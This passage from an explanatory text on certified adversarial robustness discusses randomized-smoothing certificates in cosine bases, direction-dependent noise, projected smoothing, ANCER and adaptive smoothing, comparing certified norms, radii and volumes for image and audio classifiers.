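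The guarantee is of little use against ordinary ∞-norm attacks on pixels. Raising every pixel in a channel by 0.01 changes the brightness coefficient by 32 × 0.01 = 0.32, far outside a certified radius of 0.0165. Converting the cosine guarantee back to pixels would mean dividing by another 32, so the 2-norm radius would shrink by a factor of 967 in total, compared with 55.42 for the direct conversion.

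To justify the cosine basis, Awasthi and colleagues added random perturbations to a few cosine coefficients of CIFAR-10 images. When they changed only one coefficient by a large amount, people could see the perturbation even though no pixel moved by more than 0.09. When they spread the same total change over many coefficients, it was harder to see. This suggests that an invisible perturbation should be small in the cosine basis, perhaps in addition to being small over pixels. It doesn't show that every perturbation outside the certified region is visible. A slight rise in brightness, for example, is outside the region but hard to see.

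The cosine basis may be a more natural choice for sound. Awasthi and colleagues repeated the measurement on recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, cut into frames of 1,200 values. In six trials, rank-200 projections had certified norms between 21.3 and 24.4, compared with √1200 ≈ 34.6, and lost about 5% of the signal. They did not train a classifier on these recordings.

### Noise that depends on the direction

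A designer can add more noise to some directions than to others instead of removing directions. This is equivalent to adding equal noise after a suitable first layer. If the noise on pixel i has standard deviation σᵢ, that layer is a diagonal matrix W that divides each pixel by its σᵢ, and the noise added after it has standard deviation 1. With two labels and a top share a, the certificate covers every change v for which the Euclidean length of Wv is below Φ⁻¹(a). The certified region is therefore an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise.

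*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives certificates of this form for several noise distributions. It also gives the ordinary 2-norm radius, which is the smallest σᵢ times Φ⁻¹(a), because an attacker can choose the pixel with the least noise. Raising the noise on other pixels enlarges the certified region and the ∞-norm radius, but not the 2-norm radius. For example, if half of 784 pixels have σᵢ = 0.25 and half have σᵢ = 1, the exact ∞→2 norm of the diagonal layer is 81.6, so the ∞-norm radius is Φ⁻¹(a)/81.6. Dividing the 2-norm radius by 28, the square root of 784, would give Φ⁻¹(a)/112, which is 27% smaller.

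The same paper lets the noise have a non-zero mean, which may differ from pixel to pixel. The mean has no effect on the certificate, just as a layer's biases have no effect on its sensitivity. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) derives the same result, with a separate mean and variance for each pixel. It presents its theory as the first for direction-dependent noise, although *ANCER* (2021) had already certified regions whose extent depends on direction.

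Comparisons of these methods often use the volume of the certified region. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which adds noise inside a low-dimensional subspace, reports volumes orders of magnitude larger on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. However, volume exaggerates small differences in high dimensions. Lengthening a region by 1% in each of 3,072 directions multiplies its volume by about 2 × 10¹³.

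A projection also extends the certified region in the directions it removes, as far as the range of valid pixel values allows. *Projected Randomized Smoothing* shows that attackers can fool ordinary classifiers by changing features that contribute nothing to accuracy, and the projection provably blocks those attacks. The projection doesn't increase the radius in the remaining directions.

*ANCER* goes further and chooses the noise separately for each test image to maximise the volume of its certified region. This makes the guarantee harder to use. If the system chooses new noise for the attacked image, it is no longer using the classifier that the certificate describes. For the certificate to hold, the system would have to apply the original image's noise to every input in the certified region, without knowing which image the attacker started from.

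*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* avoids this problem because its later steps adapt only to the noisy results of earlier ones, never to the clean image. The proof therefore accounts for any influence the attacker has on the adaptation. Adapting does not reduce the certified radius, but the early steps use part of the total 1/σ² that sets it.
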